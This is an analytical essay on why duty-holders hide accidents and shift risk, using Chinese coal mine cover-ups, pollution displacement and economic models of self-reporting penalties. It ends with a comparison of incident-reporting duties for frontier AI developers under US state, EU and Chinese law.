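Sixty-eight percent of the cases came from mines that held every licence they needed, although many people believed that cover-ups happened mainly at small, illegal pits. A licence may add to the temptation to hide an accident, because the regulator can suspend it. Small mines accounted for about 72 percent of the cases, and large mines, which state-owned companies often run, accounted for 19 percent. The reasons that investigators often recorded for a cover-up included the cost of halting production, the workers' lost wages and a sensitive political event coming up, such as a Party meeting.

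Victims' families often took part in return for money. By 2012 national rules required mine owners to pay about 620,000 yuan for each death, and owners who hid accidents generally paid two to three times that amount. At the Baiyun mine in Hunan, where three workers died in September 2013, the owner offered 1.3 million yuan per victim in instalments: a million at once, 200,000 after a month of silence and the last 100,000 after five months. The families agreed and declared that the men had died of a stomach disease. Some people have also murdered fellow miners for money, making the deaths look like accidents and demanding payment for keeping them secret. Chinese news media reported at least 144 such cases over two decades.

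Only 27 percent of the accidents came to light within two days, when rescuers have the best chance of finding survivors. The state's special rescue teams don't come unless someone reports the accident. About 5 percent stayed hidden for more than a year. One of these, which killed 24 miners at the Rongningfeng mine in Henan in 2009, stayed hidden for more than three years.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the authorities "rarely" impose the stiffer penalties introduced for cover-ups. Their figures support this mainly for closures. In the 80 cases with an official investigation report, the authorities fined the company in 84 percent, fined individuals in 74 percent and sent people to the courts in 61 percent. They closed the mine or suspended production in only 11 percent. So a manager whose cover-up fails has a good chance of ending up in court, while the owner usually keeps a working mine.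 The percentages don't show the size of the fines or the length of the sentences, so it is hard to say how lenient the punishment was.

### Eighty-five days at Lijiawa

On 14 July 2008, less than four weeks before the Beijing Olympics, illegally stored explosives ignited in the Lijiawa coal mine in Hebei province, about 100 miles west of Beijing. The blast killed 34 miners, and a rescue worker also died. Most of the victims were migrants from Chongqing and Sichuan. According to Xinhua's *35 killed in concealed July mine accident* (2008), the mine belonged to three brothers who had run it for years without a licence. They hid the bodies and silenced the relatives with cash and threats.

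Many people must have known about the accident, because black smoke rose over the mine, dozens of rescuers searched for nine hours, and relatives gathered at the gate. The New York Times' *Full of graft, China mining breeds death -- and secrecy* (2009) describes how local officials pretended to investigate and then issued a false report, and how the shaft was sealed with truckloads of earth.

The owners may not have started the cover-up. *Web of Silence Tied to Coal Mine Disaster* (Wang, 2009), an article in the Chinese magazine Caijing, cites unnamed sources who said that one of the brothers, Li Chengkui, reported the blast to the village and county at once, and that officials then decided to hide it. This account favours Li, so it deserves some caution, but the officials had their own reasons to hide the blast. Coal provided 40 percent of the county's revenue. Accidents with more than 30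 deaths also had to be referred to the State Council, whose investigators would have asked how an unlicensed mine had stayed open for years.

They then had to keep the press quiet. Nie (2009), in *Official gets 13 years for blast cover-up*, reports that the county's Party secretary, Li Hongxing, went to prison for telling the mine owner to bribe journalists. One journalist, who ran an office of Farmers Daily, took 200,000 yuan from the county government and was sentenced to 16 years, which a higher court upheld (Shine's *16-year sentence for journalist is upheld*). Yang and colleagues put the payments to journalists at 2.6 million yuan, and one of Wang's sources said the owner spent 38 million yuan in all on playing down the disaster. China Media Project's *Deadly mine explosion in Hebei covered up through Olympics* (2008) describes an earlier case, from 2002, in which eleven reporters, four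 of them from Xinhua, took bribes to keep quiet about an explosion that killed 37 workers.

Someone described the cover-up on an internet chat site in September. The central government stepped in, and the public learned of the accident on 7 October, 85 days after the blast. The authorities sacked 25 officials within weeks, and by November prosecutors had charged 48 officials and ten journalists.

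### Officials with something to hide

An official who has let a mine break the rules has reason to fear an investigation even before anyone dies. Jia and Nie (2017), in *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths*, tested whether such collusion leads to more deaths, using two changes in who supervised the mines. In 1998 the central government handed the management and safety supervision of China's key state-owned coal mines to the provinces, and in 2001 it took supervision back. Between those changes, a mine that wanted lenient treatment had to win over only provincial officials.

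Death rates were higher while the provinces were in charge, and they rose more where the regulator came from the province. Jia and Nie reason that locals find it easier to make secret deals, which depend on trust. An earlier version of the paper, *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2011), traced the careers of all 71 vice-governors responsible for safety in 22 provinces between 1995 and 2005. In the years of provincial control, having a native in the post was associated with about four more deaths per million tons of coal, when the average was 3.3. The result held when Jia and Nie dropped a province with an exceptionally high rate in 1998, and when they compared the same vice-governor across periods.

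The rise in deaths after 1998 could have other causes, because the mines were losing money and the government had changed their management as well as their supervision. The comparison between native and outside vice-governors is stronger evidence, since all the provinces went through the same reform. If native vice-governors had simply been better at hiding deaths, their provinces would have reported lower rates.

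Jia and Nie's model explains why there can be something to hide before an accident happens. A mine owner chooses between a safe method and a cheaper, dangerous one, and has to bribe the local government to use the dangerous one. If miners then die, officials help the owner hide it because "they will be punished together". In the 2011 version of the paper, provinces with more newspapers per person also had lower death rates, which would fit with officials avoiding such deals when they are more likely to be exposed. This evidence is weak because the number of newspapers is a crude measure of exposure, and the link was no longer statistically significant when each vice-governor was compared across periods.

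### The arithmetic of a cover-up

A few symbols make the choice clearer. Let *R* be the penalty that a duty-holder pays after reporting an incident, and *H* the total penalty if they conceal it and the authority finds out. Both include everything the duty-holder loses, such as money, freedom, a promotion or a working mine. Let *p* be the detection probability, the chance that a concealed incident comes to light (Fisman and Wang used the same letter for the chance of an accident). If hiding the incident costs nothing, concealment pays when

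*p* × *H* < *R*.

Suppose *R* is 100, *H* is 300 and *p* is 0.2. The expected penalty for concealment is 0.2 × 300 = 60, while the penalty for reporting is 100. Concealment therefore lowers the duty-holder's expected penalty by 40, even though the penalty for a failed cover-up is three times as harsh. Reporting is the better option only if *p* is above *R*/*H*, which is one third here.

Hiding an accident usually costs something. At Baiyun the three payments came to about 2 million yuan more than the legal standard. If the duty-holder in the example has to pay another 50 for silence, concealment costs 110 in total and reporting becomes the better choice. Each additional person who knows may want money, which is probably one reason managers hide small accidents completely but only understate the toll of large ones.

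China's fines seem to deter cover-ups least when the death toll is highest, because a company head's fine for neglecting safety rises with the toll, while the fine for concealment never exceeds a year's income. The table assumes that both fines apply in full after a failed cover-up.

| Deaths | Fine after reporting (share of a year's income) | Both fines after a failed cover-up | Detection probability above which reporting pays |
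|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 40% | 140% | 29% |
| 3–9 | 60% | 160% | 38% |
| 10–29 | 80% | 180% | 44% |
| 30 or more | 100% | 200% | 50% |

Large accidents are harder to hide, and a head who conceals one also risks dismissal and prison, so few heads would decide based on the fines alone. But the fines give a head less reason to report a disaster than to report a single death.

### Raising the penalty for accidents alone

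After a bad accident, governments often want tougher penalties for accidents. Suppose a government doubles *R* to 200 and leaves *H* at 300. The duty-holder with a detection probability of 0.2 still expects to lose 60 by hiding an accident, so the gain from hiding it rises from 40 to 140. Prevention doesn't improve either, because this person expects to lose 60 from an accident whatever the penalty for a reported one.

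A duty-holder with a detection probability of 0.5 used to report accidents, because concealment would have cost 150 on average and reporting only 100. At the new penalty of 200, this person conceals them. They have more reason to prevent accidents, which now cost them 150 instead of 100, but the authority no longer receives reports of those that still happen. The higher penalty brings more care without losing reports only when the detection probability is above two thirds. If the government had doubled *H* as well, the probability above which people report would have stayed at one third.

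Shanxi did something similar in the mid-2000s when it imposed a fine of one million yuan per death, payable to the local government, on top of the 200,000 yuan in compensation that owners owed for each dead miner. According to China Brief's *Safety Challenges in China's Coal Mining Industry*, this gave owners a strong incentive to settle privately with families. Reporting a death now cost an owner 1.2 million yuan, so an owner who hid one could offer the family three or four times the standard compensation and still save money. The fine also gave local authorities an income from accidents. China Brief gives no count of hidden deaths before and after the change, so the effect on concealment is inferred from the incentives.

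### Why silence spreads upward

The detection probability *p* depends largely on what other people decide to do, and penalties affect their decisions too. Suppose relatives, reporters and other outsiders would expose 20 percent of hidden accidents, and a local inspector with nothing to fear would independently expose half. The chance that an accident stays hidden is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so *p* is 0.6. Concealment costs 0.6 × 300 = 180 on average, and the mine owner reports the accident.

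Now suppose the government makes the inspector share the blame for every accident in the district, so that the inspector loses 40 if an accident is reported and 120 if a cover-up fails. If the inspector keeps quiet, only outsiders can expose the accident, so *p* falls to 0.2 and the inspector's expected loss is 0.2 × 120 = 24. The inspector therefore keeps quiet, and the owner stops reporting. Together they save 56, which leaves room for a bribe if either of them hesitates. The inspector's superior, who is held responsible for the same deaths, faces a similar choice, so sharing the penalty gives each level of government less reason to expose the level below.

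The cover-ups that Yang and colleagues collected are consistent with this. Officials took part in 7 percent of those with fewer than three deaths, 16 percent of those with three to nine, 33 percent of those with ten to 29, and four of the five with 30 or more. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that a graver accident puts more officials at risk. Mine managers may also be unable to hide 30 deaths without official help, so that attempts without it failed too early to be counted as cover-ups.

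Shared penalties give inspectors a reason to close dangerous mines, and each participant in a cover-up is another person who might talk. But participants can talk only by confessing, and they have more to confess the longer they wait. A supervisor who is held responsible for inspecting well and reporting accidents has much less to gain from silence than one who is held responsible for the number of deaths.

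### Charging less for a report

Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) proposes charging people who report their own harmful acts the penalty they could expect if they kept quiet, or slightly less. In the example, this means lowering *R* from 100 to, say, 59. The duty-holder then loses 59 by reporting and 60 on average by concealing, so reporting is the better choice.

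Cutting the penalty for a reported accident from 100 to 59 barely weakens the incentive to prevent accidents if the owner would otherwise have hidden them and expected to lose 60. Suppose a gas alarm would lower the yearly chance of an accident from 10 to 5 percent. If the owner plans to hide any accident, the alarm saves 5 percent of 60, or 3 a year. If the owner plans to report it and pay 59, the alarm saves 2.95. An owner who would have bought the alarm before the cut will almost certainly still buy it.

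An alarm that costs 4 a year is too expensive in both cases. The owner will buy it only if the authority raises the expected penalty for concealment. If *H* rises to 500, the expected penalty is 100, so the authority can charge 99 for a report, and the alarm saves the owner nearly 5 a year. The authority can charge a lot for a report as long as the expected penalty for hiding the accident is higher.

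Kaplow and Shavell also showed that the authority saves money, because it doesn't have to investigate people who have already come forward. People who dislike risk gain too, since they pay a known amount instead of risking a larger penalty. The state can threaten concealers with prison at little cost, because few people will conceal. When an accident traps miners underground, a quick report may also save lives.

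The right discount depends on how likely the authority is to find out anyway. At a detection probability of 0.2, a reporter should pay a little less than 60 instead of the 300 for a failed cover-up. If police have enough evidence to raise the probability to 0.9, the reporter should pay nearly 270. A discount that stays the same until the arrest rewards people for waiting. Kaplow and Shavell thought that in practice penalties often fell too little for those who came forward. The rules in Fujian have the same weakness, since they don't list honest reporting among the grounds for leniency.

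The scheme is hard to defend in public when detection is rare. At a detection probability of 0.02, the authority could charge no more than 6 for a reported accident, which the victims' families would rightly find insulting. The authority can solve this problem by detecting more accidents. If it raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4, it can charge 119, more than the original 100, and still receive the report.

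### Companies that avoid looking

People can only report problems they know about. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued that holding companies liable for their employees' crimes can discourage those companies from looking for the crimes. Looking deters employees by making them more likely to be caught, but it also produces evidence that the authorities can use against the company for the crimes that still occur.

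Suppose employees break the safety rules ten times a year, and the authorities discover a fifth of the breaches and fine the company 300 for each. The company expects to pay 10 × 0.2 × 300 = 600. It then starts auditing itself, and the breaches fall to eight. But the audits leave records, which double the share of breaches the authorities discover, so the company expects to pay 8 × 0.4 × 300 = 960. The workplace is safer, but the company is 360 worse off, before counting the cost of the audits. The audits would have to cut the breaches to five to bring the expected fines back down to 600.

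Mines have the same problem with gas monitors, since without a monitor there is no warning for managers to be caught disregarding. After a gas explosion killed 32 miners in Henan in October 2010, it came out that gas levels had exceeded the standard 22 hours earlier and that the managers had disregarded the warning, according to Jia and Nie.

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, built on this by comparing liability rules. Under strict liability, a company pays for its employees' wrongdoing however hard it tried to prevent it. This encourages measures that make wrongdoing harder without making it more visible, such as better financial controls or higher pay for honest managers. It does less to encourage companies to monitor, investigate and report. Employees can guess this, so a manager's threat to report them isn't very credible.

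Under a duty-based rule, a company pays only if it failed to take the required steps, so it can look for wrongdoing safely. But it also escapes the cost of the harm it causes, and so has too little reason to cut back a dangerous business. Arlen and Kraakman favour a combination, with high penalties that fall sharply, but never to zero, for companies that monitor and report. In the example, if the auditing company finds and reports all eight breaches and pays 59 for each, it pays 472 instead of the 600 it would expect to pay without audits. Auditing is then worthwhile if it costs less than 128.

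Arlen and Kraakman wrote mainly about deliberate wrongdoing, and they say their analysis needs some changes to apply to accidents. Hamdani and Klement make a related argument about professional firms, such as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which unravelled after a criminal conviction. They say penalties harsh enough to destroy a firm can discourage it from monitoring its own staff.

### What the arithmetic assumes

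The analysis so far assumes that the duty-holder knows *p*, weighs the options calmly, can pay any penalty and is aware of the incident, but each assumption fails in some cases.

Nobody knows the probability of detection, including the authority that sets the discount. Yang and colleagues' cases can't be used to estimate it, because they don't include the cover-ups that succeeded. Duty-holders have to guess, and their guesses differ. If the penalty for a reported accident is 59, people who think they have a 10 percent chance of being caught expect to lose only 30 by hiding it, so they will still hide it. An owner with a remote mine and a friendly inspector may well be right that the chance is that low. A single discount therefore brings in reports mainly from people who already thought they were likely to be caught.

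Multiplying *p* by *H* also implies that doubling the penalty works as well as doubling the chance of detection. Castriota and Tonin (2019), in *Stay or Flee?*, tested this by studying Italian drivers who had caused an accident. Drivers were about 20 percent more likely to flee in darkness, when witnesses see less, but two reforms that increased the penalties for fleeing had no significant effect. Drivers decide within seconds, while mine owners have hours or days, so owners may give penalties more weight. Still, cover-ups in China continued after a very severe punishment. VOA reported in 2002 that a court had sentenced the Party secretary of Nandan county to death for taking bribes and abusing power, after an attempt to hide a tin mine flood that killed 81 people. Six years later, officials at Lijiawa hid 35 deaths.

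Many people don't calculate whether hiding an accident would benefit them. *Battle for our Souls* (2023), a law article, starts from psychological evidence that people care about others, decide mostly by intuition and respond to social condemnation as well as to punishment. If Wang's sources are right, the Lijiawa owner's first reaction was to call the authorities. Tonin, Castriota and Rondinella found that Italian drivers who hit pedestrians fled much less often in provinces with more social capital (roughly, trust and civic engagement). Conscience could explain this, or more bystanders in those provinces may call the police, which would raise *p*. Either way, not everyone who would benefit from concealment will conceal. An organisation can also weaken these instincts, for example by leaving the decision to whoever has the most to lose.

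Personal wealth limits how far *H* can rise. If a mine manager owns 100 and an accident already costs 100, there is nothing left to take for hiding it. Concealment has an expected cost of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the manager conceals. Kaplow and Shavell's scheme still works, but only if the authority charges less than 20 for a report. Companies have more money, which is one of Arlen and Kraakman's reasons for holding them liable alongside their employees. Prison can be used when a person has too little money to fine, but it is expensive, and judges may refuse to impose a long sentence for a minor failure just because it is hard to detect. The sentence for hiding an accident also has to be below the maximum, because otherwise the people hiding it would risk nothing more by threatening witnesses. Career penalties are limited too. Once a vice-mayor has lost a promotion over a single accident, only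 dismissal or prison can still deter a false report.

The assumption that the duty-holder knows about the incident usually holds for a mine explosion, but not for a slow chemical leak. Kaplow and Shavell note that a company may not even know that a substance it uses is a regulated poison. Ignorance can also be the cheapest option. Suppose the authority charges 59 for an incident that the duty-holder reports, 300 for one that it tries and fails to hide, and the ordinary 100 if the authority discovers one that the duty-holder didn't know about. At a detection probability of 0.2, the average cost is 59 for reporting, 60 for concealment, and 20 for not knowing.

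The discount for reporting does nothing about this, because it applies only to people who have already looked for leaks. But a fairly small penalty for not looking may be enough. If there is a one in ten chance that something has leaked, a duty-holder who tests for leaks and reports any they find expects to lose 5.9, while one who doesn't test expects to lose 2. An expected fine of 4 for skipping the test, whether or not anything has leaked, would make up the difference, though the fine would also need to cover the cost of the test.

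## Moving risk and blame to where they are not counted

A duty-holder can also improve their record through risk displacement, which means moving danger to a place, group or category that the rule does not cover. Suppose a mining company hires a contractor for its most dangerous tunnelling, and two of the contractor's workers die. If the rule covers only the company's own employees, the company can truthfully report a year without deaths. If every entry in the record is correct, the penalties for false reports don't apply, and raising them may even make displacement more attractive than hiding accidents.

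In Chinese coal mining, the two often occur together. Yang and colleagues, citing Geng and Saleh, note that official statistics frequently exclude subcontracted workers. In *Challenging the emerging narrative*, Geng and Saleh (2015) suggested that the official figures might understate coal-mining deaths by a factor of five when all reasons for undercounting are included. Even an error that large would leave most of the fall in coal deaths intact, so Wright's conclusion still stands.

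The Liushenyu mine's records listed 124 people underground when a gas explosion killed 82 people there in May 2026, but rescuers found that 247 had gone down, more than 100 of them without location cards. These details come from a machine-written digest that accompanies Caixin's *China Mine Blast Exposes Illegal Labor, Untaxed Coal Trade* (2026). Workers in unauthorised parts of mines like this often have no gas sensors either. Many are older people from poorer provinces who lack the qualifications that front-line miners now need, so they find work through subcontractors. The tracking system sounds an alarm when a miner has been underground for more than eight hours, but miners without cards often worked 12 to 16 hours.

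The false headcount was concealment, but dangerous work had also moved to an unregistered part of the mine. Rules on sensors, qualifications and shifts made the registered part safer but more expensive to run, which gave the owners a reason to dig where they could ignore those rules. Another reason was the untaxed profit from the hidden coal, which may have been about 700 million yuan a year. A coal trader estimated that the mine produced three times its approved output.

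### Why effort follows the reward

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained why strong rewards for one task can do harm elsewhere. In their opening example, a school pays teachers according to pupils' test scores, and the teachers may stop teaching whatever the tests don't cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

In a simple version of their model, a worker puts effort *t*₁ into one task and *t*₂ into another. The employer sees an imperfect measure of each and pays a fixed wage plus *a*₁ for each unit of the first and *a*₂ for each unit of the second. The worker chooses the efforts that maximise

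*a*₁*t*₁ + *a*₂*t*₂ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂),

where *C* is the personal cost of working. This cost depends only on total effort, so an extra hour is equally tiring whichever task it goes to, and the worker spends it on the task that pays more. If nobody can measure the second task, *a*₂ is zero, and any reward at all for the first draws the whole effort there.

In an invented example, an inspector can work on preventing accidents or on reducing the dust that causes lung disease, and *h* hours a week on either prevents √*h* deaths a year. On a fixed salary the inspector works 40 hours and is happy to split them equally, which prevents about 4.5 deaths of each kind, or 8.9 in all. The government then offers a bonus for preventing accidents. The inspector now works 50 hours, all on accidents, and prevents 7.1 deaths. Accident deaths prevented have risen by 58 percent without any cheating, but total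 deaths prevented have fallen by a fifth. The inspector would have to work 80 hours a week on accidents to prevent 8.9 deaths again.

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be best even when one task is easy to measure. They also suggest splitting jobs, with one person doing the measurable tasks for strong rewards and another doing the rest on steadier pay. These measures matter less when the tasks don't compete for effort. Better ventilation clears both explosive gas and dust, so an inspector rewarded only for preventing explosions would still protect some workers' lungs.

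Chinese city leaders provide a rough test, because economic growth helps them win promotion but they are no longer eligible after age 57. In *GDP or Life?*, Hu found that deaths in workplace accidents fell by 19.3 percent after a city's leader reached 58. Most of the fall came from smaller accidents, while major accidents, which can ruin a leader's chances of promotion, hardly changed. Hu's explanation is that local governments had relaxed safety rules in less hazardous industries while their leaders were still competing on growth. Changes in the size of the economy or its mix of industries did not explain the result.

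False figures are also an unlikely explanation. Leaders with no promotion to lose have less reason to hide deaths, so if hiding had been the main problem, recorded deaths should have risen after leaders turned 58. It is more puzzling that the death ceilings, which also covered small accidents, did not give younger leaders enough reason to prevent those accidents. Perhaps ceilings based on the previous year's deaths let them carry on as before, while growth always earned more credit.

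### The disease that takes twenty years

In 2001, accidents killed 5.07 Chinese coal miners for every million tons of coal mined. By 2015 the rate had fallen 97 percent, to 0.156. Meanwhile, more workers were falling ill with pneumoconiosis, an incurable scarring of the lungs caused by inhaling dust. *Focusing on Coal Workers' Lung Diseases* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports more than 20,000 new cases of its two main types each year from 2010. The researchers say that mines and the government put more money and effort into preventing accidents because accidents are visible and immediate.

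Death ceilings cover accidents, so a miner's death from lung disease doesn't count toward them. The miner may also die far from the mine. About 90 percent of patients are migrant workers from the countryside, who can't seek compensation from their urban employers, according to Think Global Health.

Even the size of the problem is uncertain. Han and colleagues report an average of 723 recorded deaths a year from 2007 to 2011, after which the health authorities' figures are unavailable. Huang's *Remembering all coal's victims* cites more than 6,000 deaths a year from coal dust, based on statistics from the coal safety regulator. Kerswell and Deng's *The Political Economy of Pneumoconiosis in China's Mining Industry* (2020) reports that China had recorded about 870,000 cases by the end of 2018, while a charity that helps patients estimated 6 million. Part of the gap probably arises because few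 workers get health examinations and the diagnostic criteria are strict.

The rise in disease is still weak evidence that accident targets made dust worse. Miners who develop the disease have typically worked for about 20 years, so someone diagnosed in 2015 may have started in 1995, long before the death ceilings. New cases later fell from 27,992 in 2016 to the 15,898 that *The burden of pneumoconiosis in China* gives for 2019. The figures are better evidence of neglect, because the targets gave officials no reason to deal with the existing danger from dust.

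Mechanisation may be a clearer case of displacement. Machines reduce the number of people working under a dangerous roof, but Han and colleagues warn that the machines also cut and drill more rock, which produces quartz dust that is more harmful than coal dust. A regulator that counts only accidents would see the benefit at once but might never see the harm. It could measure dust in the air on any shift, without waiting 20 years for lung disease to appear.

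### Pollution at the edge of a province

Water pollution offers better evidence of displacement because researchers can see exactly where the factories are. In 2001 China's central government set a target to cut pollutant discharges by 10 percent within five years, and officials' evaluations depended partly on the results. Cai, Chen and Gong (2016), in *Polluting thy neighbor*, studied places where 24 major rivers flow from one province into another. They compared groups of four neighbouring counties: the last riverside county in the upstream province, the first riverside county in the downstream province, and a neighbour of each that was not on the river.

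Water-polluting industries, such as paper and textiles, might cluster in upstream provinces for reasons other than sending pollution downstream, such as natural resources. Cai and colleagues therefore compared them with cleaner industries in the same counties. Along the river, the value added (roughly, output minus the cost of materials) of polluting industries relative to cleaner ones was about 18 percent higher on the upstream side of the border. Away from the river, the gap was about 3 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. Combining the two comparisons, they estimated that being the last riverside county in a province raised polluting industries' value added by about 20 percent.

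Similar groups of counties in the middle of provinces showed no such effect. In 2004, water-polluting firms in the last county also paid 11.5 percent less in pollution fees than those in interior counties, after allowing for their size and production, apparently because officials were more lenient with them.

A province's total included its last county, so officials were not exploiting a gap in the count. But the central government estimated discharges with a formula instead of measuring them, and the dirty water mostly harmed people in another province. The country also missed its target, as chemical oxygen demand (COD), a standard measure of organic pollution in water, had fallen only 2 percent by 2005.

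From 2003, China's central government gave more weight to readings from monitoring stations on the rivers. A station can detect only pollution from upstream. He, Wang and Zhang, in *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, compared polluting firms just above the stations with those just below. Firms this close together should otherwise be similar. Those upstream emitted over 57 percent less COD and were over 24 percent less productive, mainly because they had spent more on treatment equipment and cleaner processes.

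The productivity gap appeared only after 2003 and extended only a few kilometres upstream. It was small and statistically insignificant in cities whose Party secretary was too old to hope for promotion. It was larger around automatic stations, whose readings are harder for local officials to alter. So officials seem to have put more pressure on nearby upstream firms where they couldn't easily falsify the readings. The comparison doesn't show that downstream firms polluted more than before, because officials may simply have left them alone.

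A better target can include some of the displaced risk. From 2005, the promotion of local officials in China depended more explicitly on cutting chemical oxygen demand (COD), a measure of water pollution, and the central government paid special attention to pollution that crossed provincial borders. *Pollution Control Effort at China's River Borders* (Kahn, Li and Zhao, 2013) used readings from 499 stations between 2004 and 2010 and found that COD fell faster at the borders than inside provinces. Local governments control which land factories can use, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study. New firms in the pulp and paper industry, the main source of COD, became less likely to open near rivers.

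But petroleum, lead, mercury and phenol, which are more harmful to health than COD but were not included in the targets, did not fall faster at the borders. Firms can also change when they pollute. VoxChina's *Pollution in the Rain* describes research that used daily readings from 147 automatic stations between 2014 and 2019 to study firms that release waste when rain will mask it.

### Blame that stops at the bottom

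Blame can also shift to people who had little control over the danger. On 6 April 2026, a loader driver at a coal-washing plant in Shouyang county, Shanxi, tipped coal into a pit, which buried and killed a worker named Liu. Liu had started in March, without a contract or work-injury insurance. 大河报's *官方发布"工人遭铲车卸料掩埋死亡"调查报告，3名公职人员被追责* (2026) reports the official findings. The county published them on the same day the newspaper reported the family's complaint that they had heard nothing for over two months.

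The first direct cause the investigators listed was that Liu had entered the loader's working area against the rules. The others included the driver's lack of training and the large lumps of waste rock blocking the coal, which Liu had gone in to clear. The investigators listed the lack of a warning light or siren as an indirect cause, along with Liu's dark clothes. They also noted that glare through an open doorway made it hard for the driver to see anyone in the pit. A siren might have saved Liu despite the dark clothes, and only the plant's managers could have installed one.

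The investigators recommended prosecuting the head of the company as well as the driver. But the officials they named included the head of a township safety station and a section chief in the county energy bureau, neither of them senior. Because only one person had died, the county handled the investigation, which meant judging its own departments.

Blame tends to reach more senior people after worse accidents. *Chinese safety official investigated over deadly Liushenyu Coal Mine blast* (Liang, 2026) reports that the investigations extended beyond the county's Party chief to Zhang Heping, a deputy director of the provincial emergency management department. Disciplinary authorities from three other districts and counties took the cases of the three county emergency officials, according to Global Times, which should make it harder for colleagues to protect them. After an explosion killed nine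 people at a fireworks factory in Hunan in June 2025, the authorities held 32 public officials accountable, and 11 people were awaiting trial when the investigators' report came out in October 2026 (蔺, 2026, *32 public officials punished over deadly fireworks blast in Hunan*). These cases show that the consequences don't fall only on junior staff, but they are too few to show how often senior people escape them after small accidents that attract little attention.

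The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the nearest human operator, who takes the blame when an automated system fails. This protects the system and the people who designed it, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots made serious errors, but the automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them at a very bad moment.

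Operators sometimes deserve blame, because some are careless. But it is fair to ask whether the person had the information, time and authority to prevent the accident. An employee who has to approve hundreds of an AI agent's actions a day may have the authority but not the time.

### Records that protect the writer

People who expect blame also have a reason to collect evidence that they did their job. The Shouyang investigators criticised the plant for having no training files. The plant probably hadn't trained its workers properly, but a plant that trained nobody and kept neat files would have looked better. Local Party and government leaders have a similar incentive, because the 2018 rules exempt a leader who fully carried out the listed duties, and records are the easiest way to prove it.

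Conduct responsibility therefore has its own version of the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described. An investigator can check whether a form exists much more easily than whether an inspection was any good. Suppose an inspector works 40 hours a week and has to make ten visits, which allows four hours for each. If the forms take an hour per visit, three hours are left for looking around and travelling. If new rules require photographs, signatures and a second report, and the paperwork takes three hours, only one is left. Either way, the record will show ten visits a week. The deputy township head in Huize led 18 inspections without finding the illegal mining, and would have looked diligent on paper.

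Party leaders have recognised the problem, which they call "formalism", or work done for appearance. In March 2019 the General Office of the Party's Central Committee issued a notice against excessive inspections and excessive demands for proof of work. It called for cutting documents and meetings for counties and lower levels by 30 to 50 percent, though an office could meet the target for documents by merging three notices into one. It also told officials to limit one-vote vetoes and not to use signed responsibility pledges to push responsibility downwards, although the central authorities used such tools for safety themselves.

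Some records do make work safer. A log of gas readings helps investigators find out what happened, even though it can embarrass the mine operator who keeps it. A signed statement that an official attended a safety meeting mainly protects the official.

### Whether displacement is a price worth paying

A defender of strict targets can reply that no government can tackle every hazard at once, and that progress on the worst one requires neglecting lesser dangers for a while. This argument is strong for Chinese coal mines, where recorded accident deaths were nearly 6,800 lower in 2020 than in 2002. To cancel that gain, the targets would have had to cause about as many extra deaths a year elsewhere, which is more than the regulator's estimate of all annual deaths from coal dust around 2010. Most of the miners who died from dust had probably inhaled much of it before the targets existed.

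The rivers also seem to have become cleaner overall. He and colleagues report that industrial emissions of COD fell by 27.6 percent between 2000 and 2007, far more than firms within a few kilometres of the stations could have achieved alone. Average water quality at the stations improved by more than 0.6 of a grade on a six-grade scale between 2002 and 2007, but this is weaker evidence because officials were trying to improve those particular readings.

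The reply holds only if the government counted the worst hazard. If lead and mercury do more harm than COD, it did not. Accidents may have been the worst hazard in coal mines in 2002, but by about 2010, according to the figures Huang cites, dust was killing far more miners. Officials were still held responsible for accidents, so the case for neglecting dust weakened as the accident figures improved.

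Displacement can also make progress more expensive. Firms just upstream of a monitoring station spent heavily to remove pollution, while firms downstream may not have taken the cheap first steps. The same total reduction would probably have cost less if officials had spread the effort more evenly.

China has also found a way to reduce displacement at provincial borders. In 2011 it began a scheme on the Xin'an River, which flows from Anhui into the wealthier Zhejiang province (VoxChina). Under schemes of this kind, upstream and downstream provinces pay each other, partly according to results. *Combating Crossborder Externalities* (Chen, Graff Zivin and colleagues) found that the programme reduced the pollution crossing provincial borders and sharply cut emissions from upstream firms. A downstream province can measure the water that arrives and has the power to bargain over it, unlike a retired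 miner with scarred lungs who lives in a village hundreds of miles from the pit.

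## Who answers for AI safety under current rules

China's Work Safety Law makes the head of a company personally responsible for seven duties and takes the fine out of that person's income. AI safety laws seldom do anything like this. In the United States and the European Union (EU), the company that trains the model holds the duties and pays any fine. China does fine individuals, but under a computer network law that covers AI companies only because they run networks. The table shows the main reporting duties as of early December 2026.

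| Jurisdiction | Who must report | What they must report | First report due | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (in force) | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | The same | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | The same | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
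| EU | Companies offering the most capable general-purpose models | "Serious incidents" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China | Anyone operating a network | Cybersecurity incidents, probably above the lowest tier | 1 to 4 hours | 10 million yuan for the operator, 1 million for an individual |

### One definition in three American states

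*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates.

Large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. This is conduct responsibility, but the company writes most of its own duties. The Legislature listed ten subjects that a framework must cover, such as the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company, but set no standard for any of them. A company that promises to have outsiders test every model breaks the law if it skips a test, but it could instead promise to consult outsiders when it sees fit, which is much harder to violate. Developers also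 may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

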